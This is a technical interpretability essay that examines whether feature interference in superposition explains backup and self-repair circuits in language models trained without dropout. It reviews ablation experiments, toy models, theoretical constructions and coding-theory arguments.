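Release alone cannot explain one of their results. When they removed a layer's contribution completely, the similarity between the missing contribution and the next layer's output became positive in some cases, most strongly in early layers. Release could only raise that similarity to zero. A positive value means that the next layer was writing some of what the missing layer would have written, as a backup would. They caution that removing a whole layer's contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in training.

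The two families without this pattern of correction were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. Patrawala and colleagues point out that both have dropout steps after their attention and MLP layers, which may be the reason. This is only suggestive, because the two families differ from the others in many ways, and a model can include dropout steps but be trained with the dropout rate set to zero. If dropout does discourage layers from cancelling each other, models trained without it should show more suppression release. Comparing total compensation could then make them look as redundant as models trained with dropout, even if they had fewer backups.

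### What is left for true backup

The strongest case for true backup still comes from GPT-2 Small, where McDougall and colleagues found that the later backup heads work differently from the negative heads. When a name mover copies "Mary", its output makes the negative heads attend more to that name and the backup heads attend less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less, while the backup heads attend to it more and copy it, which adds new support for the answer rather than only reducing suppression.

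This also fits the dose experiment. The name movers suppress the backup heads through connections that exist in the intact model, so the backup heads can be both counterweights and true backups.

In the preprint, McDougall and colleagues looked for the signal that suppresses the backup heads. They tested whether it is the part of a name mover's output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", since this part indicates that the model is already predicting the right name. When they removed this part from what the later heads received, most of the backup heads hardly changed. The signal must therefore be mostly in the rest of the name mover's output, but the researchers did not identify it.

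Gong and colleagues' freezing experiment suggests that true backup accounts for roughly a quarter to two fifths of the compensation on this task, measured against the about 2.2 logits that the model restored. That estimate and the 39% for copy suppression come from different experiments, and components can respond to each other, so adding the two shares may not give their combined contribution.

GPT-2 Small also has a simpler kind of backup, between the two negative heads. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a token, the model no longer predicts it strongly, so head 11.10 has little left to suppress. If an experimenter ablates 10.7, the prediction is still strong at the next layer, and 11.10 suppresses it instead. The preprint attributes up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss to this connection. Two heads that do the same job one after the other, each responding to what is in the residual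 stream, are enough to produce this serial redundancy, and neither needs to detect that the other has failed.

There is less evidence of true backup in models trained without dropout. In Pythia-12B, the known suppressors and rescaling account for about half of what the model restored, and the other half may include suppressors nobody has identified. McGrath and colleagues saw a later attention layer contribute more after they ablated an earlier one, and neuron 4907 in Mistral behaves like a small backup. In GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues showed that an earlier head's output inhibits particular later heads, and that those heads copy the answer once the inhibition is removed. No study seems to have shown this in a model trained without dropout.

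## The argument that interference makes backup circuits worthwhile

If models trained without dropout do learn backups, something other than dropout must make them worth learning. Nanda considered a neuron that represents two features, A and B. When both are present, the model computes each less reliably. He guessed that this might harm performance enough to justify backup circuits, either serial or parallel. McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as a possible cause of compensation only in a parenthesis in their list of open questions, and they don't explain how it would lead to backups.

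Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Components serve several features.
2. When two features that share a component are active together, each disturbs the computation of the other.
3. This happens often enough to raise the model's loss.
4. A second circuit for the same feature would fail on different inputs.
5. The second circuit is worth more than it costs.
6. Training finds it.

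All six have to hold. There is good evidence for the first two and much less for the rest.

### Premise 1: components serve several features

In a model with more features than neurons, some features have to share neurons, and most neurons in language models do seem to lack a single simple meaning. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a project in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity.

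Nanda's guess requires superposition, not just neurons that respond to several features. The same post stresses that a neuron can respond to unrelated things without any superposition. Suppose feature A raises neurons 1 and 2 by one unit each, while feature B raises neuron 1 by one unit and lowers neuron 2 by one unit. Both neurons respond to both features, but half the sum of the two changes gives A exactly, and half the difference gives B exactly, even when both are present. Later layers can avoid interference this way only if there are no more features than neurons. According to the post, superposition probably causes a substantial part of the sharing in real models.

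#### Superposition in attention heads

The best-documented backups are attention heads, and Nanda was unsure whether superposition occurs in heads. He thought each head might represent many features without any feature being spread over several heads. Later studies of small models suggest that both kinds of sharing occur.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a substitute for each attention layer of Pythia-160M. It has about 6,000 simple heads in place of the original 12. Each simple head writes along a single direction, and only 64 are active on any token. The researchers then counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of each simple head's output. About half of the simple heads needed only one original head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth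 needed more. The paper's main text gives a lower figure of about 25% for simple heads spread over several original heads. One simple head, which predicts repeats of the word "you", drew almost equally on two original heads in the same layer. The standard Pythia models were apparently trained without dropout, so a model can spread a function over several heads without it.

A single attention head can also have several functions. He et al. cite earlier work on successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also handle acronyms, copying and greater-than comparisons.

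In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into parts meant to do one small job each, without assuming that a part belongs to a single head. In the layer they studied most closely, every part that determines where heads attend spanned more than one head. One pair of parts makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and deleting one of the pair greatly reduced this attention in all the heads that had shown it strongly. The head that attends most to the previous token gives that token only about 60% of its attention and also helps with other tasks, such as finding earlier punctuation.

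Several heads can share a function without being spare copies of one another. Bushnaq and colleagues asked whether the heads that attend to recent tokens carry the same information, perhaps to protect against noise. The directions these heads read from overlapped about as much as random directions would, or slightly less. The researchers found "very limited, but nonzero, redundancy" and suggest that several heads can read more information than one.

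Theoretical work also suggests that heads divide the work. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) gives constructions that reduce interference by dividing the relations between tokens among many heads. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), a toy attention model used a separate pair of heads for each task when it had enough heads. With three heads for two tasks, it used all three for both, and one of them had a negative role in one task and a positive role in the other. The heads shared tasks because there were too few to give each task its own pair, so none were spare.

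One result does suggest that heads make up for each other's flaws. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that no head in the second layer of its model attended perfectly to the correct token. When the researchers sharpened one head's attention, that head did better on its own, but the whole model often did worse. They offer this as preliminary evidence that the heads work in superposition.

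### Premise 2: features that are active together disturb each other

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways overlapping features can interfere. In alternating interference, one active feature makes another look partly active, as when a Bible verse produced a stray 0.5 in the Python detector. In simultaneous interference, both features are active and each looks stronger than it should.

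Nanda's guess is about interference between features that are present together. Alternating interference is much more common, because it requires only one feature to be present. A backup would not help with it, because no signal is missing and the model needs to suppress a false one. Interference may therefore be a better reason to learn suppression than to learn backups.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) that overlap predicts mistakes in unaltered language models. They used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and focused on those where the model could answer each step separately. They recorded the model's internal vector for each step, subtracted the average vector for similar questions, and measured how much the two vectors overlapped. Llama-3.2-3B was less accurate on the combined question when the overlap was larger.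 When they grouped the questions by overlap, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.86. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed a similar pattern.

The researchers found the same with facts in other languages. The more the vector for an English fact overlapped with the directions typical of another language, the more likely the model was to get that fact wrong in that language. The only exception was Chinese in Qwen, a model that may store facts in Chinese directly.

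These are correlations, and Lu and colleagues didn't vary the overlap to test whether accuracy would change. A model might represent two concepts too similarly because it has learned them poorly, though this is less likely because the models could answer the separate steps.

Lu and colleagues point out that overlap doesn't have to cause errors, because without noise an ideal decoder can recover a few active features exactly, even from overlapping directions. They assume that real models decode less accurately than this, and their results fit that assumption.

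Models may also have a way of removing interference that doesn't involve backups. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, disturbed the residual stream early in six language models and measured how much it changed near the end. Small disturbances had almost no effect. The researchers then compared disturbances along one likely feature direction, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two. They described the point at which a disturbance takes effect by the equation

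x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ = 1

Here x₁ and x₂ are the sizes of the disturbance along the two directions, each divided by the size needed to have an effect along that direction alone. If p is 2, a mixture needs to be as large as a disturbance along a single direction to have an effect, and if p is larger, it needs to be larger. In Gemma 2 9B, the median p was 2.30 for likely feature directions and 2.02 for random ones. At a p of 2.3, an equal mixture needs to be about 5% larger than a disturbance along one direction to have an effect.

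We would expect this if models filter out the mixed signals that interference produces and let real features through. The measured effect is small, but the true effect may be larger, because using slightly wrong feature directions lowered the exponent in a toy model with known features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also say that the insensitivity to small disturbances could be general robustness unrelated to error correction. If models do correct interference this way, backups have less of it to repair.

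### Premise 3: collisions are frequent enough to matter

Superposition is practical because features are rare, and this rarity also means that two features seldom collide by being active together. According to *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026), the chance of a collision is proportional to the square of how often each feature occurs. If every feature becomes half as common, collisions become a quarter as common.

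Suppose a neuron serves features A and B, each active on 1% of tokens. In a million tokens, A is active on 10,000. If the features are independent, B is also active on 1% of those, so they collide on 100 tokens. If they tend to occur in the same texts and B is active on 20% of A's tokens, they collide on 2,000.

Suppose the neuron adds 3 logits to the margin when A is present, and a collision removes this contribution. With two candidate tokens, as in the dropout calculation, each collision lowers the margin from 3 to 0 and raises the loss by 0.644, from 0.049 to 0.693. Averaged over all tokens, the increase is 0.00006 if A and B are independent and 0.0013 if they are correlated. A backup for A could reduce the average loss by at most this much, and by less if collisions only weaken the contribution.

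Dropout at a rate of 10% would remove the same contribution on 1,000 of A's 10,000 tokens. Independent collisions are ten times rarer, which would fit Nanda's impression that redundancy is weaker without dropout. But the correlated collisions are twice as common as dropout failures. A neuron may also represent many more than two features. If A shared its neuron with ten independent features, each active on 1% of tokens, at least one of them would be present on 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of A's tokens, making collisions almost as common as dropout failures.

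However, training affects which features share a neuron. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* notes that models can superpose features that rarely occur together. Models that do this avoid interference between features that often occur together, which is where a backup would help most. Important features may also be less exposed to interference. When Elhage and colleagues made the features in their toy networks sparser, the least important ones began to share dimensions first.

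When correlated features do overlap, the overlap can help if they are active together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to store which words occur in passages of internet text, using fewer dimensions than there were words. The networks arranged the words so that ones that often occur together reinforced one another, and used thresholds to avoid detecting absent words.

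The case that interference does substantial harm is stronger if we count many weak overlaps in the residual stream instead of rare collisions at one neuron. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small have an average squared overlap of 1/768. Suppose 100 other features are active, each as strongly as A. Their contributions to a reading of A partly cancel, but typically still add up to √(100/768), or about 0.36, of A's own signal. This noise would be present on every token.

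*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, discusses evidence that such noise affects the loss of real models. It describes a toy model by Liu et al. (2025), a different team from the one that studied dropout. In that model, the loss caused by interference falls in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows. The same team compared open language models of different widths and found that the loss fell roughly as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m. The survey cautions that this match doesn't identify what causes the loss throughout the network.

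If weak overlaps cause much of the loss, the natural remedy would be parallel redundancy. Averaging four copies with independent noise would halve the noise on every token. A backup that stays inactive until another component fails would not reduce the noise during normal operation.

### Premise 4: the second circuit fails on different inputs

A second circuit helps only if it works when the first one fails, which depends on where the interference arises. If it arises in the main neuron, a second neuron that A shares with a different feature will usually still work. But if the interference is in the residual stream that both circuits read, they get the same corrupted input. The backup name movers may have this problem, since Rushing and Nanda found that these heads can work from the same input as the main name movers.

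Even if A shares each of the two neurons with a different feature, both circuits can fail on the same text. In the table, the main circuit fails when B appears with A, and the backup fails when C appears with A. Otherwise the backup works perfectly. The counts are per million tokens.

| How often B and C accompany A | Main circuit fails | Both fail | Failures repaired | Average loss saved per token |
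|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C each on 1% of A's tokens, independently | 100 | 1 | 99% | 0.00006 |
| B on 20%, C on 1%, independently | 2,000 | 20 | 99% | 0.0013 |
| B and C each on 20%, independently | 2,000 | 400 | 80% | 0.0010 |
| B and C each on 20%, usually together | 2,000 | 1,600 | 20% | 0.0003 |

In the last row, C is present on 80% of the tokens where A and B collide, which could happen if all three belong to one topic. Prieto and colleagues found that correlated features form clusters of related meaning, so the features that overlap with A are more likely to also occur with each other.

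The heads that Bushnaq and colleagues studied read from directions that overlapped no more than random ones would, so different features would probably interfere with different heads. But those heads also carried mostly different information, so they were not backups for one another. A good backup has to read the same feature as the main circuit without picking up the features that interfere with the main circuit. No study seems to have checked whether a known backup does both.

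### Premises 5 and 6: the backup pays, and training finds it

Whether a backup is worth the capacity it uses depends on what else the model could do with that capacity, such as giving B its own neuron so that A and B stop interfering with each other.

Training might also fail to find a worthwhile backup. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains that when features are sparse, a model has much less incentive to handle two together than to handle each alone. Random variation between training batches, or a penalty on large weights, could swamp such a small incentive. The post uses this to explain why features might stay mixed in the same neurons even when separating them would be better, but the argument applies equally to backups. If A and B are independent, only one in a hundred of A's tokens provides any incentive to learn a backup for A. On the other 99, the main circuit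 works, and a backup that still added its contribution would make the model overconfident.

Training is long enough that even rare collisions happen many times. A and B would collide 30 million times in 300 billion tokens. The model also may not need to build a backup from scratch. A head that already moves names in other texts only needs a connection that inhibits it when an earlier head has already moved the name. Models do learn connections of this general kind. Patrawala and colleagues saw layers begin to oppose the layer before them early in OLMo's training.

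### Would a backup respond to interference?

A serial backup stays inactive while it receives a signal that the main component has acted. Ablation removes that signal, but interference adds something to it, so a backup that responds to ablation might not respond to interference.

Suppose the main component's signal normally has a strength of 1, and the backup contributes 0.7 − 0.7a logits, where a is the strength it reads. If another feature pushes the signal down to 0.4, the backup contributes 0.42, just as it would after a partial ablation. If the other feature pushes the signal up to 1.4, the backup contributes −0.28, which is also in the right direction because the signal is too strong.

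Interference could also make the signal's content wrong without changing its strength. For example, it might cause a name mover to attend to "John" and copy that name instead of "Mary". If the backups only detect that a name mover has acted, they will stay inactive although the answer is wrong. McDougall and colleagues found that the part of the name movers' output that directly favours "Mary" is not the main thing that inhibits most of the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. The main inhibitor may therefore be a general signal that a name mover has acted, which would not indicate that the name is wrong. McGrath and colleagues list what the compensating heads respond to as an open question.

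The results of *Every Ablation Is a Dose* are more favourable to Nanda's guess when interference only weakens a signal. The later components in that study responded in proportion to changes within the range of natural activations, so they would not need a separate detector for failure and should respond whenever ordinary text weakens the signal they depend on. But most of the leading examples were suppressors, and the researchers set the signal themselves instead of letting another feature disturb it.

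### Backups on ordinary text

If interference is why models learn backups, then on ordinary text the backups should contribute more when the main component does badly because another feature overlaps with the one it needs.

Researchers could test this by comparing pairs of texts that require the same answer, where only one text contains the overlapping feature. The pairing matters because a head may contribute little on some texts just because its function isn't needed there. If the backup contributes more on the text with the overlapping feature, researchers could freeze it at its output from the other text. If the backup had been repairing the interference, the model should then make more mistakes.

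Researchers have studied interference errors and backup circuits separately. Lu and colleagues examined naturally occurring mistakes that can be predicted from overlap, but did not look for backups. Their questions could be a good place to look for them, although successful repairs would be among the high-overlap questions that the model still answered correctly.

Studies of backups have mostly created the failures by ablation. Gong and colleagues found that the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 Small together contribute 0.57 logits on average in the intact model and 1.68 after the three main name movers are removed. The backups are therefore somewhat active on these sentences even without ablation, but these averages don't show whether they contribute more on the sentences where the name movers do badly.

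Rushing and Nanda saw these heads move names on general text in the intact model. We would expect this if the guess is right, but it would also happen if the heads have a role other than backup on those texts. To decide between the two explanations, we would need to know whether the main name movers were failing when these heads moved names.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* could not detect a response to natural failures, because it used only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly. No study seems to have tested whether backups respond to natural interference, though work on another subject may include such a test.

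## What a second copy costs and gains when space is limited

Nanda's argument holds only if a second copy of a computation helps the model more than it hurts it. Superposition causes the interference that a copy might repair, but it also leaves the model without free space. The copy therefore has to share directions and neurons with other features, and it interferes with them.

### Two copies in the same space

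An illustrative calculation shows that these effects can cancel. Suppose a model represents each feature by a random direction of length 1 in a space of d dimensions. To read feature A, a later component takes the dot product of the current vector with A's direction. If A is active, it contributes 1. Every other active feature contributes a small random amount, with an average of zero and a variance of 1/d. With k other features active, the variances add up to k/d, so the interference has a standard deviation of

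√(k/d)

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution of such readings and finds interference of the same size. With 50 other active features and 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is √0.05, or 0.22. A component that takes any reading above 0.5 to mean A is present would be wrong about 1.3% of the time.

Suppose the model keeps two copies of every feature. With no extra dimensions, it splits the space into two blocks of 500 and gives each feature a direction in both. The standard deviation within a block is √(50/500), or 0.32, and a component that reads only one block would be wrong 5.7% of the time. The noise in the two blocks is independent, so averaging the two readings divides the standard deviation by √2, which brings it back to 0.22. Plain duplication at a fixed width therefore gains nothing here. The same holds for any number of copies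 n, because each reading has a variance of kn/d and averaging divides it by n.

The two arrangements are the same code, because averaging the readings from both blocks is equivalent to taking one reading along a direction that uses all 1,000 dimensions. A single direction is also as robust to damage as two copies. If an experimenter deletes half of the dimensions, the signal falls to 0.5 and the noise to 0.16, the same signal-to-noise ratio as in a surviving copy.

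Requiring the two copies to agree doesn't help either. A component that reports A only when both readings exceed 0.5 has a false alarm rate of 0.3% and misses A 11% of the time. A component that reads the single long direction with a threshold of 0.73 misses A just as often, but its false alarm rate is 0.06%.

The calculation assumes random directions, equally strong features, a second copy of every feature, and no noise except interference. Real models violate all of these assumptions to some extent.

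### Where a copy can help

A model could copy only its most important features. Suppose A alone gets a second random direction in the full space of 1,000 dimensions, and the model writes both directions whenever A is active. Averaging the two readings reduces the noise on A from 0.22 to 0.16. The noise on each of the other features rises only from 0.224 to 0.226, and only when A is active. However, writing A more strongly along its original direction would have the same effect, so this is a reason to write important features more strongly, but not specifically to copy them.

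A second component that reads A can help if each component makes its own errors. Suppose each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, perhaps because it shares neurons with other features. The total noise is then √(0.05 + 0.04), or 0.30, with one reader and √(0.05 + 0.02), or 0.26, with the average of two. Averaging doesn't reduce the 0.05, which comes from interference in the vector that both components read.

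Li and colleagues found that shared readings also make errors cluster. They studied a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of stored features. Every AND that involves a given feature A depends on the same reading of A, so one unlucky reading can cause many errors at once, including in a backup that uses that reading.

They also found that adjusting the thresholds avoids errors in less space. Suppose the model stores F features, of which k are active, and k is much smaller than F. Getting every AND right then takes about 8k ln F dimensions if each threshold lies midway between the two cases it separates, but only about 2k ln F if the thresholds are optimal. Optimizing the thresholds therefore cuts the required width by a factor of four without any copies.

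Spare capacity would leave room for copies, but it wouldn't make them better than other uses of the space. With another 1,000 dimensions, the model could reduce the noise to 0.16 either by adding a second block or by spreading its existing features over all 2,000 dimensions.

A serial backup takes up less space because it writes only when needed. Suppose all 50 features had second copies in separate directions. If the copies always wrote, a single reading would contain interference from 100 vectors and have a noise of 0.32. If they wrote a tenth of the time, those figures would fall to about 55 vectors and 0.23. A backup that writes in the same direction as the main component needs no additional direction, though it still uses parameters.

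However, the backup has to detect whether the main component has acted, and interference affects this reading too. With a noise of 0.22 and a threshold of 0.5, the backup would switch on by mistake 1.3% of the time. This is slightly more often than it would be needed in the earlier example of two independent features sharing a neuron, where collisions disabled the main component on only 1% of the relevant tokens. A stronger signal would fix this but add interference elsewhere.

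### Spreading a computation over shared neurons

Redundancy has a use in mathematical work on computation in superposition, where many neurons share each computation and each neuron takes part in many computations. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features. With 1,000 features, using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons.

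They instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and set its threshold so that it responds when at least two of them are active. To find out whether A and B are both active, a later component averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are 100 such neurons, and each is also connected to 5% of the other features. If A and C are active but B is not, about five of the 100 neurons respond, and the average is 0.05 when it should be 0. A component that relied on just one of these neurons would have a 5% chance of reading 1 instead of 0.

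Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of neurons. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains all the ANDs in a form that a later component can read, so training would not have to build this kind of redundancy from scratch.

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the idea from logic gates to arbitrary small neural networks. Suppose many small networks share one large network with M neurons per layer. If each small neuron had only one large neuron, two small networks active at the same time could need the same large neuron, which would then give the wrong output. The construction assigns about log M large neurons to each small neuron and averages their outputs. This makes each large neuron serve even more small networks, but Bushnaq and Mendel conclude that "this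 cost is worth it".

With k small networks active, their bound on the interference at a neuron is of the order of

w a √(k T m r log M / (M R))

where w and a are limits on the size of the small networks' weights and activations. The factor log M comes from the redundancy, because each neuron now receives stray input on behalf of log M times as many small networks. For 3,072 neurons, the number in an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, the natural logarithm is about 8, so this factor makes the bound 2.8 times larger. In return, the chance that enough copies misfire together to spoil the average tends to zero as the network gets wider.

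The original analysis underestimated how errors grow over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, published in June 2025, corrects this with a more careful allocation, in which each small neuron gets S large neurons and no two small neurons share more than one. The average squared leak from one active circuit into another is then m/M for any S. More copies make an overlap more likely, but each overlap affects only one of the S neurons in the average.

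The table shows an example with 4 neurons per circuit and 1,000 neurons in the large network. It assumes that three other circuits are active at strength 1, that their overlaps are independent, and that their leaks all add in the same direction.

| Large neurons per small neuron (S) | Chance that a given circuit overlaps | Leak from an overlap | Average squared leak per circuit | Chance that the total leak exceeds 0.5 |
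|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 0.004 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0 |

The average squared noise stays the same, as it did when the model split its space into two blocks. But rare, large errors become frequent, small ones, which a neuron with a threshold can remove. In the two-block example, the noise already came from many small overlaps, so spreading it out further would not have helped.

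These constructions show how superposition could produce redundancy without dropout, but only of the parallel kind. Removing one of S neurons lowers the average by 1/S.

### Removing noise between layers

In a network with several layers, errors in one layer carry into the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2* estimates that without correction these errors would grow by a factor of about √(Tm/M) per layer, which is above 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network. With 500 circuits (T) of 4 neurons each (m) in a network of 1,000 neurons (M), the factor is √2, so errors would grow about 32-fold in ten layers.

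The construction prevents this growth by keeping the neurons of inactive circuits at zero despite small disturbances. From layer 2 onward, the typical error in an active circuit at layer l is then about

√((l − 1) k T m² / M²)

With one of the same 500 circuits active, this comes to 0.2 at layer 6. The number of copies, S, doesn't appear in this formula either. Copies protect against unusually bad overlaps, and the thresholds control the typical error.

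*Rotations in Superposition*, published in December 2025, reports a test with hand-written weights. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle in each of six layers, using four neurons per layer, two of which only tracked whether the circuit was on. In a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, it was difficult to fit about 500 circuits, only twice as many as would fit without sharing neurons. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers said the method works when Tm²/M² is below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, m is the number of neurons each circuit uses per layer, and M is the number of neurons per layer in the network. For this network, that means fewer than 250 circuits, which would fit without superposition.

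The worst failures occurred when noise switched on inactive circuits. A backup for an active circuit wouldn't prevent this, and it would add another circuit that noise could switch on. The researchers also suspect that models like GPT-2 may not contain many more independent circuits than neurons. If so, circuits in real models interfere with one another less than the theory allows, and there is less error for backups to correct.

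Hänni and colleagues also rely on removing noise. They alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors, which lets a network carry out long computations in superposition. They therefore predicted that real models would be robust to small disturbances to their activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a more specific version of this prediction in the experiments described earlier. The pattern they found for likely feature directions, such as gender or wealth, also appeared for directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool used to look for features in activations. It did not appear for the directions in which activations vary most.

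In principle, a network can avoid these errors altogether. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, give a construction that computes many ANDs in superposition without error, provided that only a small, fixed number of inputs are active. A network with n neurons can store exponentially many features, but they prove that, for the kinds of computation they study, it can compute at most about n²/log n of them, because each one requires parameters. A network near this limit would have to compute about half as many distinct features to make room for a separate second copy of each.

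### A trained network that spreads its features

Researchers designed those networks by hand, and few trained examples exist. An early candidate appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traces its advantage to noise that mixed other inputs into the training targets.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed that noise and changed the training objective. Their network has 100 inputs, with two active on average, and must return each input unchanged if it is positive and zero otherwise. When they trained it on squared error, it computed half of the functions perfectly and ignored the others. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, led it to compute all 100 about equally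 well by spreading each feature over five to seven neurons and using each neuron for 10 to 12 features.

The network therefore learned to spread its features without dropout, because the objective penalized large errors heavily. If a feature's neurons contribute equally, removing one would lower that feature's output by about 18%, and with only one hidden layer, no later neurons could compensate. This result depended on the objective. Language models train on neither of these two objectives, so it is unclear which network they resemble.

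The network also reduced interference by making its outputs systematically too small, which requires no copies. The smaller outputs make each active feature slightly less accurate but reduce leakage into the many inactive ones.

### Redundancy as an error-correcting code

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a network as a noisy communication channel. Let C be the amount of information a layer could carry without noise, and suppose dropout erases a fraction p of the neurons in each of N layers. If the network stores information without redundancy, it loses the same fraction again at every layer, and the remaining capacity is

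C(1 − p)^N

With an ideal error-correcting code, each layer can recover what the previous one lost, and the capacity stays at

C(1 − p)

With 12 layers and a dropout rate of 10%, an ideal code keeps 90% of the original capacity, compared with 28% without the code. Redundancy is therefore worth the space it takes, but plain copies use that space inefficiently. Storing everything twice gives up half the capacity instead of a tenth, and still loses the 1% of items whose copies both disappear.

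Marshall and Kirchner confirmed that a network can learn a redundant code. When they trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout, the information it carried no longer decayed exponentially from layer to layer. In an image network, they measured how the variance of the activations was distributed over different directions. A redundant code concentrates the variance in relatively few directions, and higher dropout rates produced more concentration. A network they describe as trained without dropout also had some redundancy, mostly in its early and late layers.

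They found a less concentrated pattern throughout GPT-2 XL, which by this measure suggests little redundancy, even though OpenAI very probably trained the model with dropout. But the measure can't rule out serial backups, because a backup that stays inactive on most text contributes almost no variance.

The theory would support Nanda's guess if interference acted like dropout. But dropout erases the same fraction of neurons however much the network stores, whereas interference comes from the stored features, so adding copies creates more of it. This is why duplication reduces the damage from dropout but gained nothing in the calculation with two blocks.

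### Dropout in toy models of superposition

If redundancy uses up capacity, dropout should leave less of it for superposition. *Superposition and Dropout* tested this by adding dropout to the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which compress features into a narrow hidden layer and then reconstruct them. One set of networks had five features and two hidden neurons, and another had 20 features and five neurons.

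Without dropout, the smaller network stored all five features when they were rare, arranging them as a regular pentagon. With dropout, it never stored all five and stored at most two per neuron, one as a positive activation and the other as a negative one. In the larger network, dropout also reduced superposition when features were rare.

Dropout increased superposition in only one case, and only slightly. When features were common and differed in importance, it made the network store some of the less important ones weakly. Dropout only reduced superposition when all features were equally important.

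The main experiments used a dropout rate that the researcher calls quite aggressive, and it made the reconstructions worse. A rate of 0.15 gave intermediate results for both superposition and performance. A network trained without dropout to the same poor performance still had much more superposition, so poor performance alone doesn't explain why dropout reduced superposition.

The researcher's tentative explanation is that a feature spread over more neurons is more likely to lose at least one of them. At a dropout rate of 0.15, a feature on one neuron keeps it 85% of the time, while a feature on five neurons keeps all of them only 44% of the time. But the feature on five neurons also loses a smaller share of its signal each time, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

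*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports the loss of features under dropout, mentioned earlier, in networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons trained on three small logic tasks. Accuracy also fell as the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9. The narrowest networks lost the most features, as we would expect if redundant storage crowds out other features. This loss is compatible with Marshall and Kirchner's finding that dropout discourages neurons from specializing in one feature, because neurons can share features without superposition.

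Elhage and colleagues were especially unsure whether the geometric arrangements in their toy networks carry over to real models, and some of dropout's effects here were on those arrangements. The toy networks also have too few layers for one component to back up another. These experiments therefore could not test a reader's prediction, in a comment on *Superposition and Dropout*, that dropout would reduce superposition within a layer while increasing redundancy between layers.

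### Superposition and redundancy may compete

The toy results count against Nanda's guess. If dropout reduces superposition, models trained without it should have more superposition and therefore more interference, which should make backups more useful to learn. But Nanda and Conmy had the impression that these models have less redundancy.

Both could be true if dropout is the stronger cause of redundancy, so that removing it takes away more redundancy than the additional superposition creates. Alternatively, superposition may displace redundancy rather than cause it, because the two compete for the same space and a model trained without dropout uses its capacity for more features instead of more copies. This competition should affect parallel copies most, since a serial backup takes up little of the residual stream while it is inactive.

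If interference drives redundancy, then among models trained without dropout, those that pack their features more tightly should have more redundancy. If second copies instead compete with other features for space, those models should have less. The Pythia models allow only a rough comparison. The larger ones are wider, which reduces interference for a given number of active features, and they restored less of what they lost. This favours Nanda's guess that interference drives redundancy, but larger models probably also represent more features, so they may not be less crowded. Much of the compensation in the smallest Pythia model also came from heads that suppressed the answer less, which needs no second copy.

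## Other explanations for redundancy without dropout

An explanation of serial backup has to account for both why a model has a second component that can do a job and why that component does little until the main one fails. Several explanations don't assume that features interfere with one another. Most of these account for only one of the two facts, so more than one explanation could be right.

### Iterative inference

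Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream represents a guess at the next token and each layer reduces the error in that guess. They point out that models build up their logits gradually over many layers, and that a model can still be fairly accurate without its last layer.

On the "Mary and John" sentences, an early component would write a signal that a name needs copying, and several later heads would be able to copy it. The earliest of these heads would copy the name and probably also write a signal that the name has been copied, which would keep the others inactive. If an experimenter ablates that head, the first signal would still be in the residual stream but the second would be missing, so the next capable head would copy the name. This explanation doesn't require training to prepare any head as a spare.

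If this is right, some heads should do less when their own output is already in the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda tested this by adding a head's recorded output to the stream that the head reads, then running the model again. They added one, three and five times the original output of head 1 in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium, and the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added. They call such heads self-repressing. The proportional response resembles the standing links that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* measured.

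Adding any large vector to the residual stream could weaken a head, because the model rescales the stream before each layer, so everything else the head reads would shrink. That can't be the whole explanation, since Rushing and Nanda also found self-reinforcing heads, whose direct effect grew under the same treatment. Some heads showed a mixture of both behaviors.

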